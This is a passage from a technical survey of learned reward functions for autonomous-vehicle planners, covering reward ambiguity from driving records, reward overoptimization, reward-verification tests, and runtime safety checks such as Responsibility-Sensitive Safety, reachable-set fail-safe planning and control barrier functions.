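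Lazzati and Metelli's method gives each state-action pair its own reward and shares no information between states. In a state the expert never visited, such as the closer cut-in, their estimator for the always-optimal expert gives every action the same reward, so firm and light braking tie. They tested the centroids on 10 × 10 grids in which the movement actions reversed direction between the demonstrations and the test. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the same places. In a car, that could mean braking as late on a wet road as the human did on a dry one, which learning a reward was supposed to prevent.

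Averaging feature weights instead would carry information from one scene to the next. But if the two weights must sum to 1, the average of all the pairs that rank the gentle brake first is (0.5, 0.5). Firm and light braking also tie under that average, even though nearly every reward in the set ranks one clearly above the other.

### Gaps in driving records

Crashes are rare in driving records, so the records provide little evidence of how bad a crash is. If each of 10,000 recorded scenes offers a safe trajectory and a colliding one that are otherwise equally good, the model's expected number of collisions is about 0.45 with a collision penalty of 10 and practically zero with a penalty of 1,000. A record with no crashes is compatible with both. But for a planner that weighs risks, a 1% chance of a crash lowers the expected reward by 0.1 under the first penalty and by 10 under the second.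 Huang, Wu and Lv avoided the problem by setting the collision weight by hand. If a safety filter removes every colliding candidate before training, the data contains no information about this weight.

Speeding and tailgating cause the opposite problem, because both are common in the records. Maximum-entropy IRL matches average features, so a model fitted to drivers who average 2 metres per second above the limit will also average 2 metres per second above it. A feature such as the squared difference from the limit, which Wu, Sun and colleagues used, doesn't distinguish speeding from driving slowly, so the fit may represent habitual speeding as a low weight on keeping to the limit.

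Drivers also respond to things that the car's sensors miss. Suppose that in 100 cut-ins a driver would brake gently 80 times, brake hard 15 times and hold speed 5 times. The fitted weights are 2.0 on discomfort and 2.4 on closeness, and in the closer cut-in this reward selects firm braking. Now suppose that in one of every five cut-ins the driver sees the other car start to accelerate away and so holds speed. The driver now brakes gently 64 times, brakes hard 12 times and holds speed 24 times. The weights fall to 1.4 on discomfort and 1.2 on closeness, and the reward selects light braking. The driver was careful throughout, but the fitted reward penalizes small gaps too little when the other car isn't accelerating.

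The economic reading of the exponential formula allows for such hidden influences only if they favour each response equally often, but here the hidden information always favours holding speed. The record would look the same if the driver had been looking at a phone in one cut-in out of five, and no amount of data on discomfort and closeness could distinguish the two explanations. Skalse and co-authors have studied the general problem of assuming the wrong model of human choice, known as misspecification.

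A feature can also be a result of the driver's action rather than its cause. Suppose drivers brake for pedestrians nine times in ten, but the only feature is the distance to the car behind. That car ends up 6 metres away if the driver brakes and stays 14 metres away if the driver holds speed, so the fit gives the distance a weight of −0.27 per metre. A planner with this reward would brake even with no pedestrian in sight, because braking brings the car behind closer. Adding the pedestrian's distance as a feature helps only if the records also include pedestrians with no car behind, or cars behind with no pedestrian.

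### Mixed driving styles

A single reward fitted to several kinds of driver can favour outcomes that none of them want. Suppose five of ten drivers care mainly about comfort and usually hold speed when another car cuts in, while the other five care mainly about room and usually brake hard. Together, they brake hard four times, hold speed four times and brake gently twice. The best-fitting weight is −0.69 for both features, which means that discomfort and closeness both raise the reward. A planner using this reward would choose a response that was both rough and close over one that was neither.

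One remedy is to learn several rewards at once and estimate which of them each driver was following. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, instead lets the designer choose which style to learn from mixed data. The thesis builds on IQ-Learn, which learns Q(s, a), the long-run return of each action, and derives the reward from it as

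r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. Koev adds a penalty for the squared difference between this reward and a hand-written target, cos α × (own progress) + sin α × (effect on others). The angle α works like the social value orientation in *SocialTraj*, but here the designer sets it instead of estimating it from a driver's motion.

In a simulated junction without traffic signals, Koev trained artificial experts at 0°, 45° and 90° and mixed their driving in equal parts. The simulated car could choose only among three target speeds. The last column gives collisions per successful crossing, calculated from the other figures.

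| Policy | Collided | Crossed | Ran out of time | Collisions per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% | 0.76 |
| Learned, target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Expert, 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.41 |
| Learned, target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% | 0.50 |
| Expert, 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Learned, target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% | 11 |
| Expert, 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% | – |

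Changing the target changed what the system learned from the same data. Without a target, the car ran out of time in more than half the episodes. With a target of 0° it drove assertively, and with 45° it yielded more often. At 90° it hardly ever crossed.

The learned 45° policy collided less often than the 45° expert (23% against 25%). Koev takes this as direct evidence that the method combines driving skill from all the experts with one expert's social style, but the evidence is weak because the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The learned policy also completed fewer crossings, so it collided slightly more often per crossing than the expert.

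The method shifts some of the work of writing a reward to other tasks, since the designer still has to write both parts of the target, choose the angle and mark the area where the ego vehicle affects others. It also hasn't been tested on dangerous driving, the kind of data that causes most concern. Koev planned to mix in deliberately dangerous examples but ran out of time, so the results don't show whether a target would keep tailgating or other unsafe habits out of the reward.

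### Why searching harder finds more errors

A learned reward is most accurate for trajectories like those in its training data. A planner looks for the trajectory with the highest score, which may be high because the trajectory is good or because the reward overrates it. Suppose all trajectories are equally good and the reward's errors are independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Searching more trajectories then doesn't improve the driving, but it increases the average amount by which the reward overrates the top-scoring one, from 1.5 with 10 trajectories to 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million.

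The errors can also be systematic. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the hand-written reward encouraged both good outcomes and habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lane. A penalty on lane changes discourages moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In one of the papers, a racing program failed to find the fastest line partly because its reward kept it near the centre of the track. A learned reward can have the same fault. Rosbach and colleagues' features, for example, included distance from the lane centre.

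Choosing from a candidate set limits the damage from scoring errors. DriveIRL scores only drivable trajectories along the route, so it can't select a strange trajectory outside that set, however highly its scorer would rate it. Suppose one trajectory in 100,000 gets a wildly inflated score. An exhaustive search would always find it, while a random set of 100 would contain it about once in 1,000 planning cycles, or once every 100 seconds at ten cycles a second. Real candidates aren't random and successive scenes are similar, so the errors would probably come in clusters, with none on most roads and many in one unusual place. Quick replanning shortens the effect of a single bad choice, but not of an error that recurs every cycle.

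TreeIRL does not use the learned reward in its search. Tomov and colleagues suggest using a learned reward there, which would remove some hand-tuning, but the search could then favor trajectories that the reward wrongly scores highly.

### Comparing pairs of trajectories

Nobody can write down the true reward, so engineers can't check a learned reward against it, but they can often say which of two trajectories is better. Knox and colleagues therefore test whether a reward function gives a higher score to the trajectory that people agree is better. In their main example, a car either stays parked or drives half of its route and then crashes. Of nine published reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

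A second test measures how much risk a reward accepts. Let p be the chance of completing a trip safely at which the reward rates setting off and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 10 for a crash. The crash halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5 and staying parked scores 0, so this reward passes the first test. But setting p so that 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0 gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every completed trip. Counting the half-trips that end in crashes, the car would crash every 10 kilometres and the reward would still rate driving as highly as staying parked. In this example, the acceptable distance between crashes in kilometres always equals the crash penalty, so a standard of one crash in 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 500,000.

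Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards are inappropriate, and low crash penalties can help a program that has just started training learn to move at all. Still, the results show that published rewards can contain serious errors even when people wrote them deliberately and could read them.

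These rewards were all hand-written, but Knox and colleagues suggest that the same tests could partly evaluate learned ones. For a scorer of short trajectories, the tests would need to be shorter, comparing outcomes such as waiting at a junction, crossing safely and crossing into a collision. DriveIRL's feature scores are bounded, so its total reward has a fixed range. If a safe crossing scores higher than waiting by 1% of that range, a planner maximizing expected reward would cross at any crash risk below 1%, and possibly at higher risks. DriveIRL doesn't weigh probabilities in this way and has a separate safety filter, but its scorer alone could not represent the very low tolerance for crashes that people expect.

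Pairs of trajectories can also expose specific faults. When a car does something undesirable, an engineer can edit the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the fault, then score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. To test for the fault that unsafe training labels caused in DriveIRL, an engineer could compare a trajectory that stops a metre short of a queue with one that touches the last vehicle. However, this method checks only the pairs that someone thought to include.

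### Measuring how much the data has settled

A distance between reward functions compares them over many trajectories at once. Rescaling and shaping change a reward's raw numbers without changing the best policy, so comparing those numbers directly would be misleading. A sensible distance first removes shaping and then uses a measure that ignores scale, such as a correlation. The cautious and comfort rewards have a correlation of −0.26 over the three original responses, so they are very different even though they share the same first choice and fit the demonstrations equally well.

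Without the true reward, an engineer could train one scorer on each half of the data and compare their scores. A low correlation would show that the data doesn't determine the reward, but a high one would be less informative. If the two scorers agree perfectly in 99% of scenes and give exactly opposite scores in the other 1%, their correlation can still be 0.98, and that 1% might contain all the dangerous cut-ins. Both scorers could also have learned the same error, such as the preference for a car close behind.

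Bayesian IRL gives each candidate reward a probability and updates it in proportion to how well that reward predicts the demonstrations. If the cautious and comfort rewards are the only candidates and start at 50% each, any number of gentle brakes in the original scene leaves them there, but one firm brake in the closer cut-in raises the probability of the cautious reward to 83%. Engineers can use this calculation to find the scenes they most need to record.

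Bajgar and colleagues note that IRL on real-world problems, including DriveIRL, has generally produced a single reward with no measure of its uncertainty. Earlier Bayesian methods were mostly limited to small problems because they had to solve the planning problem again for each reward they considered, or draw very large numbers of samples. Their method learns a distribution over long-run returns and calculates the rewards from it, which requires much less computation. They tested it on simulated highway driving, video games and grids.

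The method's uncertainty estimates depend on which states it trains on, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding data from states that the expert never visited. Uncertainty about the weights also doesn't account for mistakes in the model itself. In the example of the driver who could see the other car accelerating, more recordings would make a Bayesian method increasingly confident in the wrong weights.

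The same probabilities can be used to bound a policy's loss, which is the difference between the best possible value under the true reward and the value the policy achieves. Brown and Niekum proposed calculating this loss for many plausible rewards and taking a high percentile as the bound. Suppose the planner uses the cautious reward after that one recorded firm brake. In the closer cut-in, its loss is 0 if the cautious reward is right and 1.6 if the comfort reward is right. The comfort reward still has a probability of 17%, so the 95% bound is 1.6. A second firm brake lowers that probability to 4%, and the bound falls to 0. Such a bound would show when a planner's choice depends on preferences that the data hasn't settled. But it has no fixed physical meaning, so an engineer would have to translate 1.6 into metres or braking force to judge whether it mattered.

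### A short test for a scorer

Testers who know which choices they want a planner to make may need only a few questions to check it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a policy aligned to within ε if its loss is at most ε in every state, and look for the shortest test that separates aligned systems from the rest.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correct answer rules out some weights. Suppose the tester wants gentle braking in the original cut-in and firm braking in the closer one. Let w₁ be the weight on discomfort and w₂ the weight on closeness. Ranking the gentle brake above the hard brake requires w₂ < 2w₁, ranking it above holding speed requires w₁ < 2w₂, and ranking the firm brake above the light one requires w₁ < w₂. The first and third conditions together imply the second, so the test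 needs only two questions. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions in the same way. Their conditions are strict inequalities because a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise pass.

They tried this in a simple driving simulator, where the tester could ask only which of two trajectories the system ranked higher. With an artificial tester whose true reward was known, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of these needed six questions, selected from 100 recorded preferences. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy dropped to 72%, which is far too low for approving a vehicle. People may have been less consistent than the artificial tester, or they may have judged the trajectories by something the features left out.

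A planner like DriveIRL would be easy to test this way because its scorer already assigns a number to any candidate trajectory. But the guarantee for such a short test assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester and the system share. DriveIRL's attention layer changes the effect of each feature from scene to scene, so its scorer could rank six pairs correctly and still choose badly in a seventh scene. A test for a neural scorer would need many more pairs, and the most useful would come from scenes where rewards that fit the training data equally well favor different trajectories.

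## Safety rules that constrain the planner while it drives

Testers cannot try a neural scorer in every scene, so many planners also include a simpler checker that tests trajectories while the car drives. An error by the scorer then causes a crash only if the checker also fails. DriveIRL filters its candidate trajectories before scoring them. In other designs, the planner chooses a trajectory first and the checker accepts or rejects it, so the car needs a fallback for rejected trajectories.

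The filter is easier to verify than the scorer because its task is narrower. DriveIRL's scorer has to rank good driving above mediocre driving in all kinds of traffic, using about 88,700 trained parameters. The filter only has to determine whether the car could still stop in time. That depends on five fixed parameters and a few measurements, so an engineer can work out the result on paper for every speed and gap. Retraining the scorer does not invalidate this proof.

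Rosbach and colleagues similarly use a learned reward to set the driving style and separate constraints to limit which trajectories the planner may select. They write that the reward therefore doesn't compromise safety, but they couldn't test this claim with their recordings, which had no moving traffic.

### DriveIRL's one-second rule

For each candidate, Phan-Minh and colleagues calculate what would happen if the ego vehicle followed it for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, with the braking building up at 3.5 metres per second cubed. They assume that every other vehicle meanwhile brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. The candidate passes if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres.

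Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the candidate holds that speed. The ego vehicle covers 10 metres in the first second and, if full braking began at once, another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres before stopping. The car ahead stops in 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 14.3 metres. The initial gap must therefore be at least

30 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 17.2 metres.

The gradual build-up delays full braking by 0.7 seconds and adds about 3.5 metres, which raises the required gap to 20.7 metres.

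Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this as a recursive guarantee. The car replans in well under a second, so whenever it begins a new plan, it has an escape that the filter has already checked. The car stays safe if it starts in a safe position and the other vehicles brake no harder than the rule assumes.

If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road, it stops in 6.25 metres. With an initial gap of 20.7 metres, the ego vehicle then has 27.0 metres before contact but needs 33.5 metres to stop under the rule, so it would hit the other car at about 5.7 metres per second. To stop just short of the other car with the same delay and build-up, it would have to brake at 4.7 metres per second squared, nearly twice the rule's 2.5. Braking at 2.5 is enough only if the initial gap is at least 27.3 metres or the car ahead brakes at no more than about 3.9 metres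 per second squared.

The real car might do better, because its generator includes an option to brake immediately at 5 metres per second squared. If the planner selected this option after 0.2 seconds, the car would stop in 12 metres. But stopping in that distance depends on the road surface and on how quickly the car detects the other driver's braking, and the filter checks neither.

The same fixed numbers can make the filter too strict. In the first cut-in example (a 16-metre gap, with the ego vehicle at 20 metres per second and the other car at 16), steady braking at 5 metres per second squared would keep the cars at least 10 metres apart even if the other car braked at 3.5. But the filter replaces the 5 with 2.5 after the first second, which raises the initial gap the candidate needs to about 22 metres. The filter therefore rejects even the hardest-braking candidate in the set.

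### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

DriveIRL's rule resembles Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another car as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. DriveIRL uses the candidate's own motion for the first second, where RSS uses the worst permitted acceleration.

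The safe distance depends heavily on B. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, it is 22.9 metres for B = 3.5 and 31.0 metres for B = 8. If the front car could stop instantly, it would be 37.2 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at b = 5, the distance for B = 8 falls to 17.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because a larger B covers more emergencies but makes the car so defensive that it could obstruct traffic.

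When the distance first becomes unsafe, the rear car may continue for the response time, but must then brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the rear car never hits the front car. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and a collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe. By the definition of d, the required response then prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe.

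In busy traffic, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the lowest one. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because the rules never require the car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. Such a rule could conflict with braking for the car in front.

RSS also covers cutting in, right of way and areas with limited visibility. It aims to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes an accident. It can't guarantee that the vehicle is never in one, because a car surrounded on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it. The proof also no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than B.

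*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the distance rules as formal theorems, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. Such detailed proofs are feasible because the rules are short formulas about speeds and distances.

### Reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their method checks a plan against every physically possible and legal motion of each road user.

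A road user's reachable set is the set of positions it could occupy at a given time, and it grows quickly. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 4. After one second it could be between 6 and 12 metres further on, and after two seconds between 6 and 28. In traffic, few plans could avoid every road user's reachable set for their whole length. Pek and Althoff therefore require only that the car always has a safe escape manoeuvre.

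1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker calculates the areas that they could legally occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the latest point on the intended trajectory from which the ego vehicle can still escape.
4. From that point, an optimisation program calculates a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all these areas.
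5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the plan approved in the previous cycle, including the fail-safe part if necessary.

For example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing 30 metres ahead, where a pedestrian is waiting. The intended trajectory continues over the crossing. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can continue for two seconds before it has to brake. The approved plan is to continue for two seconds and then brake to a stop at the crossing. If the pedestrian walks away before the car starts braking, the next plan replaces this one and it does not brake.

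The fail-safe trajectory must also end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. A trajectory that is free of collisions for five seconds may still leave the car one metre from a wall at full speed. In a separate paper, Pek and Althoff define sets of these safe states, called invariably safe sets, and approximate them in time that grows linearly with the number of road users.

The method guarantees that the ego vehicle causes no collision while others obey the traffic rules. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this legal safety. The guarantee requires the sensors to detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the calculation to allow for enough measurement error. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*,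 likewise limited their guarantee to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. The prediction can allow for a road user who has already broken a rule, but a first violation may leave too little time to respond. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about other people, but legal behaviour is a weaker assumption than a single figure for the front car's braking.

Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, sometimes with random steering and acceleration as the intended motion. In tests by Pek and colleagues on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner had no information about other road users. This is evidence that the checker doesn't depend on a competent planner, but not that the ride was comfortable or that the assumptions hold in ordinary traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an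 article from the Technical University of Munich, where the team developed the method, Althoff says simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

Recent planners use the same idea with newer ways of proposing actions. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model suggests driving actions, and the checker goes through them until it can verify one. Another program calculates fail-safe trajectories in parallel. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the method to hidden road users. The car follows an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, and otherwise takes its previous fallback.

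The safety argument in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* depends on two assumptions: the car starts in a safe state, and the calculated reachable sets include everything other road users could do. In practice, the planner restricts these sets to motions that obey traffic rules, which excludes, for example, a cyclist running a red light. The second assumption therefore holds only if other road users obey those rules.

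### Control barrier functions

The checks so far accept or reject whole trajectories. A control barrier function instead corrects the steering or braking command at each moment. An engineer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, and then allows only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative if it starts positive. A program selects the permitted command that is closest to the one the planner requested.

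Take the tighter cut-in, in which the other car enters 8 metres ahead and travels 4 metres per second slower. Let g be the gap, Δ the difference in speed, and

h = g − 1.5 − Δ²/(2 × 2.5).

The margin h is the distance left over, beyond a 1.5-metre buffer, if the ego vehicle brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared until the speeds match. Here h is 3.3 metres. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at u, h changes at a rate of −Δ + Δu/2.5, where Δ is the closing speed. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −4 + 1.6u ≥ −1.65, so u must be at least 1.5 metres per second squared. The required braking rises smoothly as h shrinks, from none at a gap of 16 metres to 2.5 metres per second squared at h = 0.

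If the other car brakes too, the ego vehicle must brake harder by the same amount. If the other car brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 5.0 immediately and at 6.0 once h reached zero, which may not be possible on a wet road. A valid barrier function has to ensure that the ego vehicle can always carry out at least one permitted command, and finding such a function is difficult when steering, tyre grip and several moving cars all matter.

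A related approach uses reachability analysis to compute a safety value for each state and corrects the command when that value gets too low. Exact computation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) approximates the value with a neural network. On a small-scale racing car, all 30 runs without this correction ended in a collision, after 36 metres on average. With it, the car never collided and covered an average of 187 metres in 25-second runs.

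The contrast is large, but 30 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10% per run. The task was to stay on a track, with no traffic rules or pedestrians. The filter also depends on a trained network, so it loses some of the simplicity that made a separate check attractive.

### Proving something about the scorer itself

Neural-network verification proves that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For a scorer, the statement might be that a candidate whose time to collision is under one second never outranks an otherwise identical candidate whose time to collision is four seconds.

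One method calculates the range of each unit's output from the range of its inputs. Suppose part of a network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), where x is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of −1 to 2 for the result. The true range is 0 to 1. A program can find it by treating x below 1 and x above 1 as separate cases, because each unit is linear within each case. But every unit that could be on either side of its threshold may double the number of cases, and 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

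Efficient solvers avoid most of these cases. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later programs can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically only for very small changes to one image. DriveIRL's scorer is small by comparison, but its LSTMs and attention layer multiply changing quantities together, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. A proof is probably feasible for a narrow range of values around one scene, but probably not for all traffic.

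Such a proof would also cover only the step from features to reward, so a wrong forecast could still produce a wrong score. Engineers can sometimes build the property into the network instead of proving it, for instance by restricting the network's weights so that a shorter time to collision can never raise the score.

### Learning the rules from demonstrations

Fixed rules again require people to choose numbers by hand, so some researchers learn the rules as well. Menner and colleagues set each driver's minimum distance to the median of the smallest distances in the recording. Their planner can violate this learned minimum to some degree but keeps its own collision avoidance. This division is sensible because one of the four drivers was a trained test driver who aimed to use the car's full performance. A hard check based on that driver's smallest distances would approve gaps that suit few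 other people.

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learned rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The rules combine predicates, such as "the time to collision is safe", which have a value between −1 and 1 at each moment. A positive value means true. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "Not" reverses the sign, and "A or B" takes the higher of the two values.

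One learned rule requires a trajectory to be comfortable throughout if its time to collision is safe throughout. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the rule's value is the higher of A's value with its sign flipped and B's value. For example, a trajectory that brakes sharply for no reason might have lowest values of 0.3 for safe time to collision and −0.2 for comfort. The rule's value is then the higher of −0.3 and −0.2, which is −0.2, and because this is negative, the trajectory violates the rule. If a collision were close and the first value were −0.5, the rule's value would be 0.5 and the rule would allow the sharp braking.

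Training adjusts the thresholds inside the predicates and the choice of logical operators. Because the demonstrations contain only good driving, the easiest way to score them all highly is to learn a trivial rule, one that is always true. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by steadily tightening the thresholds and favouring "and" over "or". In a test on car-following scenes, every learned rule was trivial when they removed either measure, and none was trivial with the settings they chose. The learned comfort limit for braking was 1.05 metres per second squared, close to the 1.13 found in a separate study of passengers.

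They used the rules to choose among 15 candidates in closed-loop nuPlan simulations.

| Method of choosing | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Expert-written rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural scorer | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The learned rules beat the expert's rules in five of nine scene types with log replay and in six with reactive traffic, although the paper's text reverses these results. They did slightly worse than the expert's rules when following other cars in log replay, and near pedestrians and cyclists in reactive traffic. The overall advantage of 0.02 is small. The comparison with the neural scorer covers only one earlier design, so it doesn't show that logic rules are better than neural scorers in general. In both training and evaluation, the rules received the other cars' next four seconds of motion from the recording, which no car on the road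 can have.

A more serious problem for a safety check is that the rules are learned from recordings of human driving. Another learned rule permits a trajectory to exceed the speed limit if it includes overtaking. That may describe how people drive, but a check using this rule would allow speeding during overtaking. A scorer trained on the same recordings would probably tolerate this too, so the check would approve the scorer's error instead of catching it. Both could also fail to account for something missing from the recordings, such as a type of vehicle.

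A readable rule has an advantage over a neural scorer here because an engineer can inspect it, delete the exception for overtaking and fix the threshold before the car drives. That review and separate tests then justify the rule, which the demonstrations only suggested. Reviewing FLoRA's full set would take some work, since it has 124 rules built from 83 predicates. Xiong and colleagues designed the predicates with help from a language model and checked them by hand. The method can't discover a danger that no predicate describes.

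### Harsh braking and empty candidate sets

Starting a fail-safe plan at the last possible moment interrupts the drive less often but requires harder braking. In the crossing example, the car could stop by braking at 1.7 metres per second squared if it started immediately, but would need 5 metres per second squared if it waited two seconds. Pek and Althoff chose the late start because designers usually want safety systems to intervene as late as possible. Hard braking can surprise the driver behind. Under RSS, that driver would normally be responsible for a rear-end collision, but the passengers could still be hurt.

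A car that plans for gentle emergency braking has to drive more slowly past anything that blocks its view. Suppose it can see only 20 metres ahead and needs half a second to respond. If it plans to brake at 2 metres per second squared, it can travel at no more than 8 metres per second. Planning to brake at 4 metres per second squared raises that limit to 10.8 metres per second, and planning to brake at 8 raises it to 14.3. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same conflict between comfort and excessive caution, and uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

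A filter can also reject every candidate, as the one-second rule does in the first cut-in. More candidates make this less likely. FLoRA's score in log replay rose from 0.81 with three candidates to 0.92 with 15, and hardly changed with more, though the score measures the quality of the choice, not how often every candidate was rejected. A planner still needs a fallback for when no candidate passes. CarPlanner makes an emergency stop, and Pek and Althoff's method continues with the last approved plan. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every behaviour option has its own fail-safe trajectory, and further fallback layers take over if the checker rejects the plan.

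None of these fallbacks is certain to work after an illegal cut-in, because the last approved plan was proven safe only if other drivers behave legally. An emergency stop may be the best choice left, but it is no longer proven safe.

### When perception misses an object

All these checks depend on the objects that the perception software detects. If it misses a pedestrian, RSS has no distance to calculate, the reachable-set method has no area to avoid, and DriveIRL's filter lets through a trajectory that leads to the pedestrian. The scorer uses the same list of objects, so it can't correct the error either.

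In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, the planner assumes that a road user might emerge from a hidden area. This doesn't help when the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in plain view, because the planner then treats the space as visible and empty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent sensing subsystems. If each subsystem missed a dangerous object once in about 32,000 hours and the misses were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They argue that this redundancy makes about 100,000 hours of recorded driving enough to validate the sensing. But fog or low sun can affect cameras and lidar together. If only one miss in a hundred had a cause that affected both subsystems, they would fail together about once in three million hours, more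 than 300 times as often as if the misses were unrelated.

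## Testing before deployment, from simulation to road miles

If both sensing subsystems miss the same object once in three million hours, 100 test cars driving day and night would take more than three years, on average, to record one such miss. Developers therefore begin with cheap tests that cover many situations, then move to more expensive ones that are closer to real driving.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
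|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | How closely the planner resembles the human in each scene | The effects of the planner's own actions |
| Closed-loop simulation of the planner | Collisions, rule violations and errors that build up | Perception errors, computing delays, real people |
| Full-software simulation | Faults in how the modules work together | Real tyres, real sensors, real people |
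| Closed track | Braking, steering and detection in chosen emergencies | The variety of ordinary traffic |
| Public road with a safety driver | How the whole car behaves among other drivers | What would have happened without a takeover |
| Driverless operation | Actual crash rates | How the next software version will drive |

### Why a small prediction error can hide bad driving

Most driving is routine, so average error is a poor measure of how a planner handles emergencies. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, and a pedestrian steps out in ten of them. One planner is 1 metre from the human's trajectory in every scene because it always brakes slightly early. Another is half a metre away in the routine scenes but fails to brake for the pedestrians, so it is 10 metres away in those ten. Although the second planner hits ten pedestrians, its average error is lower, at about 0.6 metres against 1.0.

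*NuPlan* (2021) introduced the nuPlan benchmark partly to avoid this weakness. The paper gives the example of an overtaking car deciding whether to continue or drop back. The right choice depends on what the other cars do next, so one comparison with a recorded trajectory can't test that choice.

Closed-loop tests on nuPlan then changed the ranking of planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reported that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better than all the leading learned planners, although the learned planners were better at predicting the human's trajectory. A hybrid of the two approaches beat 24 other entries to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found the same difference, with the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model getting the highest closed-loop scores. Neither artificially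 varying the training data nor training in closed loop removed the learned planners' difficulties.

These results are now out of date. By 2025 CarPlanner, which combines a learned generator with partly hand-written scores, came within a point of a leading rule-based planner in reactive traffic. But a model that predicts human driving well can still drive badly. Tomov and colleagues let a motion-forecasting network, trained by imitation, drive through their 7,051 nuPlan scenes. It stayed almost as close to the human's trajectory as TreeIRL did (3.86 metres against 3.75), but caused collisions in 5% of scenes, compared with 1% for TreeIRL.

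### Simulated traffic that doesn't react, or reacts too well

Tomov and colleagues keep their nuPlan simulations to 20 seconds so that the ego vehicle has little time to drift from the recording, which limits the unrealistic rear-end collisions of log replay. They treat the remaining collisions as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. In the full-software simulations, replayed cars hit the ego vehicle 0.28 times per scene when filtered DriveIRL controlled it and 0.16 to 0.19 times per scene with the other three planners.

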